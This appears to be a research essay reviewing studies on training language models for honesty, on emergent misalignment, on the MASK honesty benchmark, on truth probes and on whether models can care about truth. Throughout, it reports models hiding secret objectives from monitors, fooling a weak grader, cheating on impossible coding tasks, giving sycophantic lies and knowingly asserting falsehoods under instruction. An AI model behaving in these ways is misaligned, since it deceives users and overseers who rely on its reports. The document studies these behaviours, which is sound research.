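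The training seems to have worked largely because it gave the model dishonesty of its own to correct. When Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, supplying the wrong answers rather than teaching it to produce them, it became much worse at admitting secret objectives on two of the four tasks and revealed no details on any of the four. A model that learned to give false answers but not to admit them judged its own answers correctly only 72 per cent of the time, down from 99. The full training first made the model less honest about these questions and then corrected this, and the correction carried over to other situations.

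Samuel Marks, who worked on the Anthropic study, drew from this result the general lesson that honesty training carries over only if it takes place where the model would otherwise have lied. A model that already says elephants are bigger than mice will not become more honest by practising that answer. If he is right, training a model on questions whose answers people can check will change it little unless it has some tendency to answer those questions dishonestly.

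In another variation, Li and colleagues separated honesty from correctness by choosing very hard questions on which GPT-4.1 kept giving the same wrong answer, which it apparently held to be true. Training it to correctly call these answers false eliminated most of the benefit in the later tests, while training it to call them true restored much of the benefit. So the tendency that carried over was mainly to report what the model held to be true. This makes the method harder to use, since trainers have to know both what is true and what the model holds to be true.

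### The cost in factual errors

A model trained to give false answers and then admit them may keep giving false answers. In 2026, Chaurasia, Tan and Li tried to avoid this by changing where the wrong answers came from. *Off-policy* training used wrong answers that GPT-4.1 had not given in any of ten attempts, while *on-policy* training used mistakes the model had made itself. They then asked each version new factual questions that the original model had answered correctly, and separately tested whether it would admit a wrong answer when instructed to defend it and conceal the mistake.

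| | Off-policy training | On-policy training | No further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers to new factual questions | 48% | 11% | 9% |
| How much more often it disowned wrong answers than right ones, under orders to conceal | 48 points | 5 points | About 5 points |

On-policy training preserved the model's knowledge but hardly improved its honesty under pressure. It was also much worse than off-policy training at getting the model to reveal secret objectives. The original recipe from Li and colleagues already produced 43 per cent wrong answers. Developers could hardly offer such a model to the public as a source of facts, but they could still use it for auditing. Li and colleagues gave their trained model records of tasks that the unchanged GPT-4.1 had carried out and questioned it about them. It detected secret objectives almost as well as before, though it revealed fewer details.

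The obvious explanation is that a model partly believes its own mistakes, so disowning them does not give it practice in being honest. Chaurasia and colleagues tested this by comparing mistakes the model made in about 13 per cent of attempts with mistakes it made in about 65 per cent. The two sets led to nearly the same results. This is evidence against the explanation but does not refute it, because the model almost never gave the off-policy answers, and the difference between almost never and sometimes making a mistake might matter more than the difference between 13 and 65 per cent. The experiments used only GPT-4.1 and mostly a single training run for each version.

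Li and colleagues also found that "on-policy" mistakes were important, but they used the term for mistakes that training had taught the model to produce, regardless of where the wrong answers first came from.

### Confessions with a reward of their own

Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, tried to protect honesty from rewards that might corrupt it. After the model finished a task, they asked it to report whether it had followed its instructions. An automatic judge scored the report only for accuracy, and this score did not affect the reward for the task, so a model that had cheated lost nothing by confessing. In terms of the earlier inequality, the gain from falsehood in the report was meant to be zero, while accuracy still earned a reward.

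The researchers tested the model on other kinds of tasks, in which models sometimes cheat or make things up, and checked whether its confession mentioned the specific fault. Models confessed fairly often without the training and somewhat more often with it.

Marks doubted that this was an improvement in honesty. Nothing in the training or the tests clearly pushed the model to lie in its confessions, so there may have been no dishonesty to correct. Joglekar and colleagues examined the trained model's inaccurate confessions and attributed all of them to confusion or ambiguity rather than deliberate omission. Marks suspected that the model had simply become more thorough.

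Boaz Barak and Gabe Wu, who co-wrote the paper, replied to Marks. They had since checked the model's confessions from before the training and found no deliberate omissions there either, which supports his suspicion. Marks had also suggested that the model might only have learned to satisfy its judge, but he withdrew this after they explained that the judge used different instructions in the tests. Wu acknowledged that longer confessions might still attract more favourable verdicts, and that in some tests the trained model also confessed slightly more often to things it had not done.

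Wu's best counterexample came from a run in which the model learned to fool a weak grader about how many words its lines contained. As it got better at fooling the grader, its confessions became more honest, until it admitted the fault almost every time. The main answers in this run really were deceptive, but the researchers did not repeat the run without confession training, so they can't say how honest the confessions would have been otherwise.

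Wu also argued that trying harder to find the truth comes close to being more honest. In Williams's terms, overlooking a fault through carelessness is a failure of Accuracy, while hiding it is a failure of Sincerity. Confession training probably improved the model's Accuracy about its own conduct, which is worth having, but it had little chance to improve Sincerity because the model rarely hid anything.

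Researchers who use confessions hope that a model will be honest in a separate channel even if it lies elsewhere. When Wang and colleagues tried this, the model repeated the lies from its ordinary answers in the special channel. A later result is more encouraging. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes an "observer", a separate role within the model Qwen3.6-27B that answers questions about what the model has done or would do. Its developers trained it only for accuracy, then tested it on flattery, cheating and other misbehaviour that it had not met in training. They measured the chance that a method scores a random case of misbehaviour higher than a random innocent case, so guessing would give 0.5.

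| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Ask the untrained model about its conduct | 0.776 |
| Ask after honesty training with the recipe from Wang and colleagues | 0.864 |
| Ask after accuracy training without a separate role | 0.877 |
| Ask the observer | 0.907 |

The separate role helped, though most of the gain over the untrained model did not depend on it. The older honesty recipe also worked on a model from a different company. These scores measure how well the answers separate good conduct from bad, not how often the model tells the truth. A model could also score low because it knows too little about itself.

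### Rewarding good conduct within ordinary training

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested a broader kind of training at OpenAI in 2026. They replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual training data with realistic conversations and rewarded good conduct in them, including truthfulness, fairness and caution. In one conversation, a user writing about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a trial the model cited earlier. A good answer withdraws the claim and doesn't invent a new citation.

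Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, this model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations made for other purposes and significantly worse on three. Its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. It did better on several evaluations of deception, including deception in the use of software tools, which the added conversations did not cover.

In a stricter test, the added conversations were only about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663, and its score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400.

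In another comparison, the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, and they found no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations. This shows that the reward mattered more than the subject of the conversations. The results also fit the lesson that Marks drew. The comparison model scored only 0.406 out of 1 on new conversations of the kind used in training, which left plenty for training to correct.

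The better-behaved model also refused more often on these evaluations, in 23.9 per cent of answers compared with 13.2 per cent for the other model. Refusing is an easy way to avoid lying, but the better-behaved model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers looked only at cases where neither model refused. Truthfulness was only one of fifteen traits they rewarded, so we cannot tell from this experiment how much of the improvement came from rewarding honesty.

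A more limited approach rewards a model for recognising what it doesn't know. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a false answer. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points from answering, so it should answer only if *p* is above one half. If "I don't know" also scores −1, guessing is never worse than admitting ignorance. The table shows how the small model Llama-3.1-8B performed on one set of factual questions when it could consult retrieved documents.

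| | Correct | "I don't know" | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Trained with −1 for "I don't know" | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Trained with 0 for "I don't know" | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

About two-thirds of the drop in false answers came from the model admitting ignorance more often, and the rest came from it knowing more or using the documents better. But a model that cared only about its score would have learned the same policy. The tests used factual questions, as the training did, and nothing in them tempted the model to say something it believed was false.

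### Honesty after the reward falls

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, come closer to asking whether honesty outlasts its reward. They gave small models logic puzzles in which some facts and rules either did or did not imply a conclusion. If the conclusion did not follow, the model could say so and list everything that did follow, which earned a reward *r* if the list was correct. Or it could bluff by claiming that the conclusion followed, without a proof, which always earned a smaller reward *b*. If a model's lists are correct with probability *p*, honesty pays better on such puzzles when

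*p* × *r* > *b*.

At the start, one model's lists were correct 66 per cent of the time. The researchers rewarded an honest attempt 0.92 times as much as a bluff. In three training runs, the model's honesty fell to between 4 and 15 per cent, and after 160 steps it was at most 47 per cent. Another version of the model first trained with high rewards for honesty. When the researchers then lowered the reward to the same level, this version stayed honest at least 67 per cent of the time in all three runs.

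Honesty still earned more reward than bluffing, so this result does not show that the model had acquired a lasting attachment to honesty. The earlier training had also made its lists more reliable, raising *p* from 0.66 to 0.77, which made an honest attempt worth 0.92 × 0.77/0.66 = 1.07 times as much as a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov explain the result similarly, as a race between the growth of bluffing and the improvement of honest attempts. In another run, a model remained 83 per cent honest even though honesty was worth slightly less than bluffing when the reward fell. The initial rewards make that harder to explain, but further practice could have closed the gap.

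The clerk would be in a similar position if her employer cut her bonus after a year in which she had learned to count faster. The employer would benefit if she stayed accurate, but her accuracy wouldn't show that she would count carefully without any reward.

### Narrow training that spreads dishonesty

Dishonesty, like honesty, may spread from a narrow beginning. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write computer code with security holes and not to warn the user. The models then gave harmful advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment*.

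Later work found the same pattern in tests of honesty. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) reports that models behaved dishonestly even when only 1 per cent of their otherwise ordinary training data was harmful or incorrect. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on such examples raised the rates of dishonesty and deception in all four models tested. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained a model on bad medical advice, and its score on a general test of misconduct fell by 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of a model that had already gone through their training in good conduct fell by only 0.08. But the comparison model had not yet had any reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might account for some of this protection.

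David Africa and Jacob Pfau got a different result in July 2026. They asked Qwen 2.5 32B to work out from 400 blog posts whether each author was male or female. The model was wrong 29 per cent of the time, often after a fluent argument. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on its wrong answers, with the reasoning behind them, and another on its right ones. In a second version, they used only right answers but reversed the conclusions in the training data for one copy. They then tested all the copies on other subjects, including the 90 censored questions from Casademunt and colleagues.

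The training changed the models, but whether the training answers were true or false made almost no difference. On the censored questions, four of the copies repeated the Chinese government's account about 14 percentage points less often than the original model, whether they had learned from true or false answers. The result was similar with a second model, Gemma 3 27B.

Africa and Pfau then selected 34 persuasive wrong answers that were closer to lies, because the model apparently had the information to answer the questions correctly. A simple classifier could recover the author's sex from the model's internal state 74 per cent of the time. Training on these answers made the model repeat the government's account slightly more often but did not affect its honesty on MASK. With only 34 examples, this is weak evidence either way.

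### Why some training spreads and some doesn't

The most common explanation of emergent misalignment is that a pretrained model can imitate many characters, and later training selects among them. A programmer who knowingly gives an unsuspecting user dangerous code is probably malicious, so a model that learns to write such code may take on the rest of that character. Someone who misjudges a blogger's sex, however, is probably just mistaken. Africa and Pfau draw a similar contrast between learning to be dishonest and learning to reason badly about one subject.

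Good evidence supports this explanation. Jagadeesh and colleagues review research that found internal patterns corresponding to toxic characters, and strengthening these patterns made models misbehave in many unrelated tasks. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code did not have the same broad effect when users in the training examples requested it for a computer security class. Although the code was equally bad, writing it for a class did not suggest a bad character.

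Africa and Pfau tested whether framing matters by telling the model to play a deceiver who secretly knew the author's sex. This had no consistent effect. That result may not count against the explanation, because a model that lies on instruction is also obeying a request, much as it is when it writes insecure code for a class. The instruction made the lie explicit, but it may also have given the model an innocent reason to lie.

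Africa and Pfau also suggest that general deceptiveness might require a model to keep information private and conceal it successfully over a long period. This may be true of elaborate deception, but dishonesty can spread without it, since training on insecure code and bad medical advice had wide effects without any such history.

How false the training answers are by the model's own standards may also matter. In the experiment by Chaurasia and colleagues, the wrong answers that spread honesty furthest and did the most damage to factual accuracy were ones GPT-4.1 almost never gave. A model that can write secure code or give sound medical advice also has to depart sharply from its usual behaviour to write insecure code or give bad advice. By contrast, guessing a blogger's sex is uncertain, so even a reversed answer is not plainly false. This would explain why Africa and Pfau saw so little spread,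 but nobody has varied how plainly false the answers are while keeping everything else the same.

Dishonesty may not be a single tendency, either. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that internal signals of truth that work across most subjects fail on lies told to please the user. Training could therefore plausibly affect one kind of lie without affecting another.

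### The studies compared

The table uses "far" for tests that differ from the training in both subject and task.

| Study | What the training taught | What the researchers tested | Distance | Did the test invite or reward lying? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Honest answers to prompts that encourage deception | Five unrelated settings | Far | Yes, through prompts or earlier training | Honesty rose from 27% to 52%, and to 65% with prompting |
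| Casademunt and colleagues | General honesty | Censored political subjects | Far | Yes, through the developers' earlier training | More truthful answers, but some false ones remained |
| Li and colleagues | Owning up to wrong answers | Admitting secret objectives | Far | Yes, instructions demanded secrecy | F1 rose from 0 to 0.98 |
| Chaurasia and colleagues, on-policy version | Owning up to its own mistakes | Concealed mistakes and secret objectives | Near to far | Yes, instructions demanded concealment | Little spread, but few new factual errors |
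| Joglekar and colleagues | Accurate confessions | Confessions on other tasks | Moderate | Little sign of it | Somewhat fuller confessions |
| *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* | Accurate answers about the model's own behaviour | Detecting flattery, lying and cheating | Moderate | Yes, in several tests | Score of 0.907, against 0.776 without training |
| Jagadeesh and colleagues | Good conduct in realistic conversations | 53 other evaluations | Near to far | Yes, in many of them | Better on 44 |
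| Wei and colleagues | Answering only when likely to be right | Factual questions | Near | No | False answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% |
| Bottman and Oblomkov | Honest answers to puzzles, at a generous rate | The same puzzles at a lower rate | Near | Yes, bluffing always paid | At least 67% honest |
| Africa and Pfau | False but plausible reasoning | Censored subjects and other tests | Far | Yes, in some tests | Little spread of dishonesty |
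| Betley and colleagues | Insecure code | Unrelated conversations | Far | Mostly not | Harmful and deceptive answers |

The tests that were far from the training setting and invited lying are the most informative about honesty training. Several of them showed large gains, but a good deal of dishonesty remained. With the best combination of training and prompting that Wang and colleagues found, the models still answered dishonestly about a third of the time.

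### Settings that the model takes to be unobserved

None of these experiments isolates a setting that the model treats as unrewarded and unobserved. Even when nobody is scoring its honesty, a model might answer honestly because the situation resembles those in which somebody did.

Many of the tests contain strong hints of this kind. Li and colleagues asked the model outright whether it had a hidden objective, after a task in which it had to avoid getting caught by a monitor. In the hidden-goal setting, Wang and colleagues typically asked the model about secret objectives and told it to be completely honest. Few real users talk like this, so a model could learn to be honest only with auditors.

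Jagadeesh and colleagues partly addressed the problem by using data from real conversations in 16 of their 53 evaluations. Their model did better on 14 of the 16, so the improvement extended beyond artificial tests. But the average gain on those 16 was 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 across all 53, which implies about 11.5 on the other 37. The real conversations may have left less room for improvement, or the model may have behaved better when it recognised a test, which the researchers do not rule out. A model could also treat real conversations as scored, since developers do train models on them.

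This uncertainty weakens good results more than bad ones. A model that lies when it suspects a test is unlikely to be more honest elsewhere, but a model that tells the truth when it suspects a test may still lie when it expects nobody to check.

Researchers could test honesty better by asking a model the same questions twice and changing only whether it expects anyone to read or score its answers. This change is hard to make convincingly, because announcements that nobody is watching are typical of tests. Researchers would also need to establish what the model expected without relying on its answers, since the experiment is meant to judge whether those answers are honest.

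## Whether a language model can care about truth

An agent that cares about truth, as a means or as an end, must hold some things to be true, distinguish a claim's being true from its sounding right or pleasing an evaluator, and let that distinction influence what it does. The warehouse clerk easily does all three. For language models, there is fairly good evidence about the first and mixed evidence about the second, and philosophers disagree about what the third involves.

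### Why a text predictor might track the truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2024) reject one argument against ascribing beliefs to language models. The argument is that pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, whether or not it was true, so tracking the truth seems useless to it. Natural selection doesn't reward true beliefs directly either, but an animal that keeps track of food and predators will usually leave more descendants. Keeping track of the truth may help a model predict text in much the same way.

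Suppose a document says that a van left its depot at 9.40, drove for 50 minutes in total, and stopped for an hour on the way, and that the arrival time comes next. A language model may never have been trained on a description of that journey, so the best way for it to predict the time is to work out that the van arrived at 11.30.

However, truth does not always help a model predict text. If most people who write about a subject make the same mistake, the best prediction repeats it. True beliefs help the clerk because the world determines whether her plans succeed, whereas a prediction in pretraining succeeds if it matches what somebody wrote. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that whether models have beliefs is an empirical question, which nobody can settle from the training objective alone.

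*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* proposes four conditions for counting something inside a model as a belief. It should be mostly accurate. It should be coherent, so that a model that rates a claim as likely rates its denial as unlikely. It should also work the same way across subjects and affect what the model does.

### Asking for a belief, then applying pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, use a simpler definition. They count a model as believing something if it gives that answer consistently when nobody is pressing it to lie. Their benchmark contains 1,500 examples, each about a checkable fact such as the American poverty rate in 2020. The test has three steps:

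1. The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms. If the answers agree, and answers to related questions fit them, they record a belief. Otherwise they record that the model has none.
2. In a separate conversation, they give the model a reason to lie, for example by asking for a press statement on behalf of someone who would prefer a different fact.
3. A second language model works out what each reply asserts. If the statement under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

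When people labelled 150 examples by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict 86.4 per cent of the time.

This procedure measures honesty separately from accuracy. Among 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to hold more correct beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but to be less honest under pressure (−0.60). A test that only counted correct answers would have made these models look more honest.

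A weakness of the definition of belief is that a model trained to give the same false answer in every ordinary conversation would count as believing that answer, and so as honest when it repeated the answer under pressure. Some of the censored models that Casademunt and colleagues studied might count as honest for this reason.

A model's honesty score is the percentage of examples in which it does not lie, so evasive replies raise the score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6 per cent of examples and therefore scored 73.4. No model that Ren and colleagues reported was openly truthful in more than 46 per cent of examples. Among the examples where Claude 3.7 Sonnet either lied or was openly truthful, it was therefore truthful at most 46/(46 + 26.6) = 63 per cent of the time.

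In a LessWrong discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of its developers defended letting evasive answers pass, on the grounds that a model that always evades the question never states a falsehood. The developer acknowledged that misleading omissions also count as evasion. Saint Athanasius's reply to his pursuers, "Not far away", would probably pass.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. The table combines results from three sets of examples. Ren and colleagues reported results on the full set, Scale Labs' *MASK* uses 500 unpublished examples, and *Honesty & Hallucinations* gives Anthropic's own results on the published examples. Because the sets differ, small differences between models are unreliable.

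| Model | Examples used | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | Full set | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | Full set | 55.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Full set | 73.4% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Unpublished | 42.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental | Unpublished | 55.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) | Unpublished | 95.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Published | 89.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Published | 90.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Published | 95.4% |

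The improvement may be partly due to how the test was made. According to Scale Labs, contributors wrote the prompts to expose failures in a group of models from 2024, so newer models may have different weaknesses.

The improvement has not been steady either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a lower honesty rate for the model than for other Claude models since Mythos Preview. When instructions called for it, the model wrote that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids. It noted in its written reasoning that these claims were false but made them anyway, partly because it judged that they would do little harm. In a separate audit, the model made fewer false claims to have finished tasks and flattered users less than its predecessors did.

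### Lying or playing a part

A reader of *Superintelligence Strategy*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter that announced the MASK results, objected to describing the results as dishonesty. More capable models may be better both at stating facts and at taking on whatever role a prompt implies. If so, a model that says something false in a role may not be lying, just as an actor isn't lying when he says on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark.

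Ren and colleagues tried to rule this out by excluding obvious fiction and writing prompts whose results could plausibly mislead a real audience. But they built the intention to mislead into the situations and did not check whether each model had it. A model might know that the claim was false and still treat the request as a writing exercise, as seems to have happened in some of the Mythos 5.1 cases.

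Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked at what happens inside a model that plays a historical figure. They used *probes*, which read a property off a model's internal activity. As a model processes a sentence, it produces thousands of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

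score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + ...

Researchers choose a probe's weights so that known true statements score high and known false ones score low. They can then apply the probe to new statements.

Sturgeon and colleagues set the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. They then tested Llama 3.3 70B on claims people once believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light. They also had the model assert each falsehood, challenged it, and checked whether it relied on the falsehood to answer a further question.

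| Training | Rise in the probe's score | Defended the falsehood | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Training on a written account of the character, then on self-descriptions | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row covers different falsehoods, many about historical atrocities, so the comparison is inexact. Still, the first row suggests that a model can learn to talk like Darwin while its internal record of the facts hardly changes. Telling the model to play Darwin also had little effect on that record.

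This shows that the model does not adopt its character's beliefs. It could still be lying, because liars, like actors, know that what they say is false. The difference is that liars expect the audience to believe it. The second row also shows that behaviour and internal activity can diverge. Character training made the model defend falsehoods about as stubbornly as emergent misalignment did, but changed the probe's score less than half as much.

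Sturgeon and colleagues warn that a probe may measure something close to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. One of their results partly supports this worry. The old falsehoods scored 0.43 after the first kind of training, which implies that they scored about 0.38 before it. The probe apparently placed these once-respected errors more than a third of the way from false to true before the model had played any character.

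### One sense of truth or several

A model that cares about truth should have a way of recognising it that works on more than one subject. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained on ordinary statements failed on denials such as "Paris is not in France". Other researchers concluded that models have several separate notions of truth.

Ying and colleagues think language models have both general and specialised notions of truth. They trained probes on truths of five kinds: definitions, facts, logical inferences, events in fiction, and ethical conduct. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. For example, a probe trained on definitions such as "A triangle has three sides" also worked on fictional events such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". The same probes nearly always failed on *sycophantic lies*, answers the model changes to please the user. They ranked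 an honest answer above a sycophantic lie only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

To collect such lies, the researchers asked a model a science question, then asked it again while posing as a user who claimed relevant expertise and favoured another answer. If the model switched, they counted its new answer as a lie. But when someone with a doctorate in mathematics says the answer is A, that is evidence for A, so a model that switches may have changed its belief. A truth probe would then be correct not to flag the new answer as a lie. Ren and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding prompts that could reasonably change a model's belief.

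A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together, including the sycophantic ones, worked well on every kind. So the models do contain a general signal, but researchers can easily miss it if they look at one kind at a time.

They can also miss it by comparing probes in the wrong way. Researchers usually measure the angle between two probes' weights, but many activations barely vary, so their weights hardly affect a probe's score. Suppose two probes read only two activations, and probe A has the weights (1, 5) and probe B the weights (1, −5). Their cosine similarity, which runs from −1 for opposites to 1 for a perfect match, is (1 − 25)/26 = −0.92. But if the first activation has a variance of 100 and the second only 0.01, the probes will agree about almost every sentence. Weighting the comparison by these variances gives (100 − 0.25)/(100 + 0.25) = 0.995. Ying and colleagues found that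 the weighted measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary one.

It is less clear that models use the general signal. When the researchers artificially strengthened signals specific to one subject, the model usually favoured correct answers to factual questions slightly more, but strengthening the general signal made it favour them slightly less. By Levinstein and Herrmann's standards, the general signal does well on uniformity and poorly on use. The effects were small, and factual questions may be a poor test of a signal that also covers flattery.

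Ying and colleagues also compared models before and after *post-training*, which is everything developers do after pretraining, including approval training. When probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction were tested on sycophantic answers in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama, they ranked 74 per cent of the pairs correctly before post-training and 62 per cent after. In an 8-billion-parameter version, the figure fell from 74 to 59 per cent. Post-training seems to make models represent sycophantic answers less like other falsehoods. This could help explain why trained assistants flatter more, but the comparison does not show which part of post-training was responsible, or whether the internal change causes the flattery.

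### What is true and what sounds true

A model could have a signal that separates most true statements from false ones without any grasp of truth, because most true statements also sound true. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) published a test in September that separates being true from sounding true. They showed models correctly labelled examples of obvious truths, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and obvious falsehoods, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. Then they asked about common misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.

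A model can continue the list by saying what is true or what sounds true, and the examples fit both rules equally well. Only the surprising cases show which rule it has learned. Similarly, Christiano's two reporters agreed on every case that people could check.

Wen and colleagues ran this test on saved copies of two families of models, OLMo3 and Apertus, from many stages of pretraining. The models switched back and forth between what sounds true and what is true, sometimes from one saved copy to the next, rather than moving gradually towards what is true. On a similar arithmetic test, OLMo3-32B scored 81 per cent after 2.17 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0 after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 after 2.21 trillion, while its results on ordinary tests stayed steady.

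Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since a model that had lost so much probably wouldn't recover it so quickly. Wen and colleagues suggest that shallow and deeper ways of answering compete for the model's limited capacity, and that recent training data determines which one the model uses. Larger models switched less on easy tasks but still switched on harder ones. When copies from different points in pretraining were trained on insecure code, some became more misaligned and others slightly less, so the effects of later training may depend on when pretraining stops.

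These models were unfinished, and an assistant's later training might settle the matter either way. But the result is a reason to be cautious about any model that has shown a grasp of truth only on examples where the true answer is also the obvious one. It also bears on whether a model can care about truth, because someone who wants what sounds true doesn't care about truth, and neither does someone who wants the feeling of being right, even if both usually end up with true beliefs.

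### Whether chatbots bullshit

Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit*, which became a book in 2005, distinguishes the bullshitter from the liar. A liar has to pay attention to the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true. Frankfurt's example is Fania Pascal, who told her friend, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, that she felt like a dog that had been run over after having her tonsils out. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she did not know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt takes his complaint to be that she had not tried to get her description right.

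Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) applied this account to OpenAI's chatbot in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They argue that its makers designed it to produce text that looks human rather than to convey the truth. They call its output at least "soft" bullshit, which requires only a lack of concern for truth. "Hard" bullshit also involves trying to mislead an audience about one's aims, and whether ChatGPT produces it depends on whether it can have intentions. They prefer this description to the usual word "hallucination", which suggests that a model has misperceived something it was trying to see.

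Fisher (2024) replied in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential* that models can bullshit but need not. She argues that a model bullshits if it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true, and that suitable safeguards can prevent this. How much a model bullshits therefore depends on how it is made, as with human speakers.

The argument from design is also weak because the purpose of training does not determine what goes on in the trained system. Natural selection did not have truth as its purpose either, yet people can care about truth. The purpose of training has also changed, since developers now often reward correct answers directly. Evidence about particular models is more informative. In the experiment by Liang and colleagues, the model became more indifferent to truth when training rewarded it for satisfying customers, so it could not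 have been completely indifferent from the start.

Another objection is that only something that could care about truth can be indifferent to it. Nobody has checked the sentence in a fortune cookie, but if anyone was indifferent to whether it was true, it was the person who wrote it. By the same reasoning, a language model can be indifferent to truth only if it could care about it. This objection is strong against calling a model a bullshitter but weaker against calling its output bullshit.

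### Caring with and without feeling

On a *functional* account, a state counts as caring because of what it does. A system cares about truth if something in it leads it to find out what is true, report it, and correct its own errors, in both familiar and unfamiliar situations, and to give up other things it favours to do so. The quantity *v* in the earlier model is functional in this sense, and the definition doesn't require *v* to belong to a living thing.

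The functionalist standard for caring may seem too easy to satisfy, since a thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees and few people would say that it cares about the temperature. A functionalist can reply that the thermostat does hardly any of what caring involves. It cannot suspect that its sensor is faulty and check, whereas the clerk who hears about a crate behind the racking goes to look.

Other philosophers think caring needs more than this. In *Caring and Internality* (2007), Jaworska argues that caring is made up of emotions, such as joy when the thing one cares about does well and fear when it is in danger. Frankfurt himself, in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982), held that people who care about something open themselves to loss when it is harmed. Hans Jonas traced concern to life itself, because an organism must keep acting to go on existing. John Haugeland complained in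 1979 that computers "don't give a damn".

Mill's breakdown supports the view that feeling matters, since he kept working for his causes when he thought he no longer cared about them. A functionalist has to say that something in his conduct changed too, perhaps how readily he would have taken up a new cause. But people care about truth for decades and feel nothing about it for most of that time. If caring requires only that someone be able to have the feeling, then even on this view it is largely a matter of dispositions.

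Asking a language model what it feels will not settle whether it cares about truth. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 often remarks that it may describe its situation positively only because of its training, and the same doubt applies to a model's claim that it loves the truth.

The functional account is enough to settle whether a model's truthfulness would outlast its rewards, because that depends on how the model is disposed to behave. Villagers who rely on a pool of information could rely on a contributor who felt nothing, provided its *v* was high enough. But we may need the richer account to settle whether truth matters *to* the model, or whether it deserves credit for being honest. Williams's requirement that people make sense of truthfulness through their other values and emotions falls somewhere between the two accounts. A model might connect honesty with fairness and respect for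 its listener, and act on those connections, without resenting a lie or being ashamed of one. Williams did not have to decide whether that would be enough.

### What truth could be a means to

A model can care about truth instrumentally only if truth serves some other end it has, and it lacks the usual ones, such as paying rent or feeding children. This gives us reason to doubt that a model's concern for truth could only be instrumental, even though intrinsic concern sounds more demanding.

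A language model may have ends in a borrowed or limited sense. A model that is booking flights needs to know when they leave, so it has the same kind of reason for accuracy as a traveller, one that favours Accuracy over Sincerity. The model's reason lasts only as long as the task. A reward-seeking model would have a more lasting end, and truth would serve that end wherever scoring was reliable.

If a system has neither a task nor an interest in reward, it cannot care about truth as a means, since there is nothing for truth to be a means to. It might still answer truthfully out of something like habit, or because truth is itself one of the things it is disposed to pursue. Ends cannot all be means to further ends, so any system that cares about something as a means must also care about something as an end. On the functional account, truth could be that end.

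A model without projects would also be free of some temptations, such as the money that the clerk's manager offers her. Its *g* would come mainly from instructions and from any habit of pleasing people left over from training. A small *v* might then be enough to keep it honest in most conversations, but not where approval training had rewarded flattery.

### What developers ask for

Two companies have published documents that set out how their models should behave. Anthropic published the current version of Claude's constitution in January 2026. It states that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive the people it deals with, which rules out white lies and false impressions created by true statements. Claude should also express as much confidence as the evidence supports. These rules cover only sincere assertions, so writing an essay or playing a role at the user's request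 is not lying.

The constitution gives mainly instrumental reasons for honesty. As AI systems become more capable and influential, people will need to be able to trust what they say. Claude also talks to so many people that a lie that seemed kind in one conversation could damage trust in all the others. Another reason is that being honest includes tracking the truth and refusing to deceive oneself, so on this view practising Sincerity helps the model maintain Accuracy.

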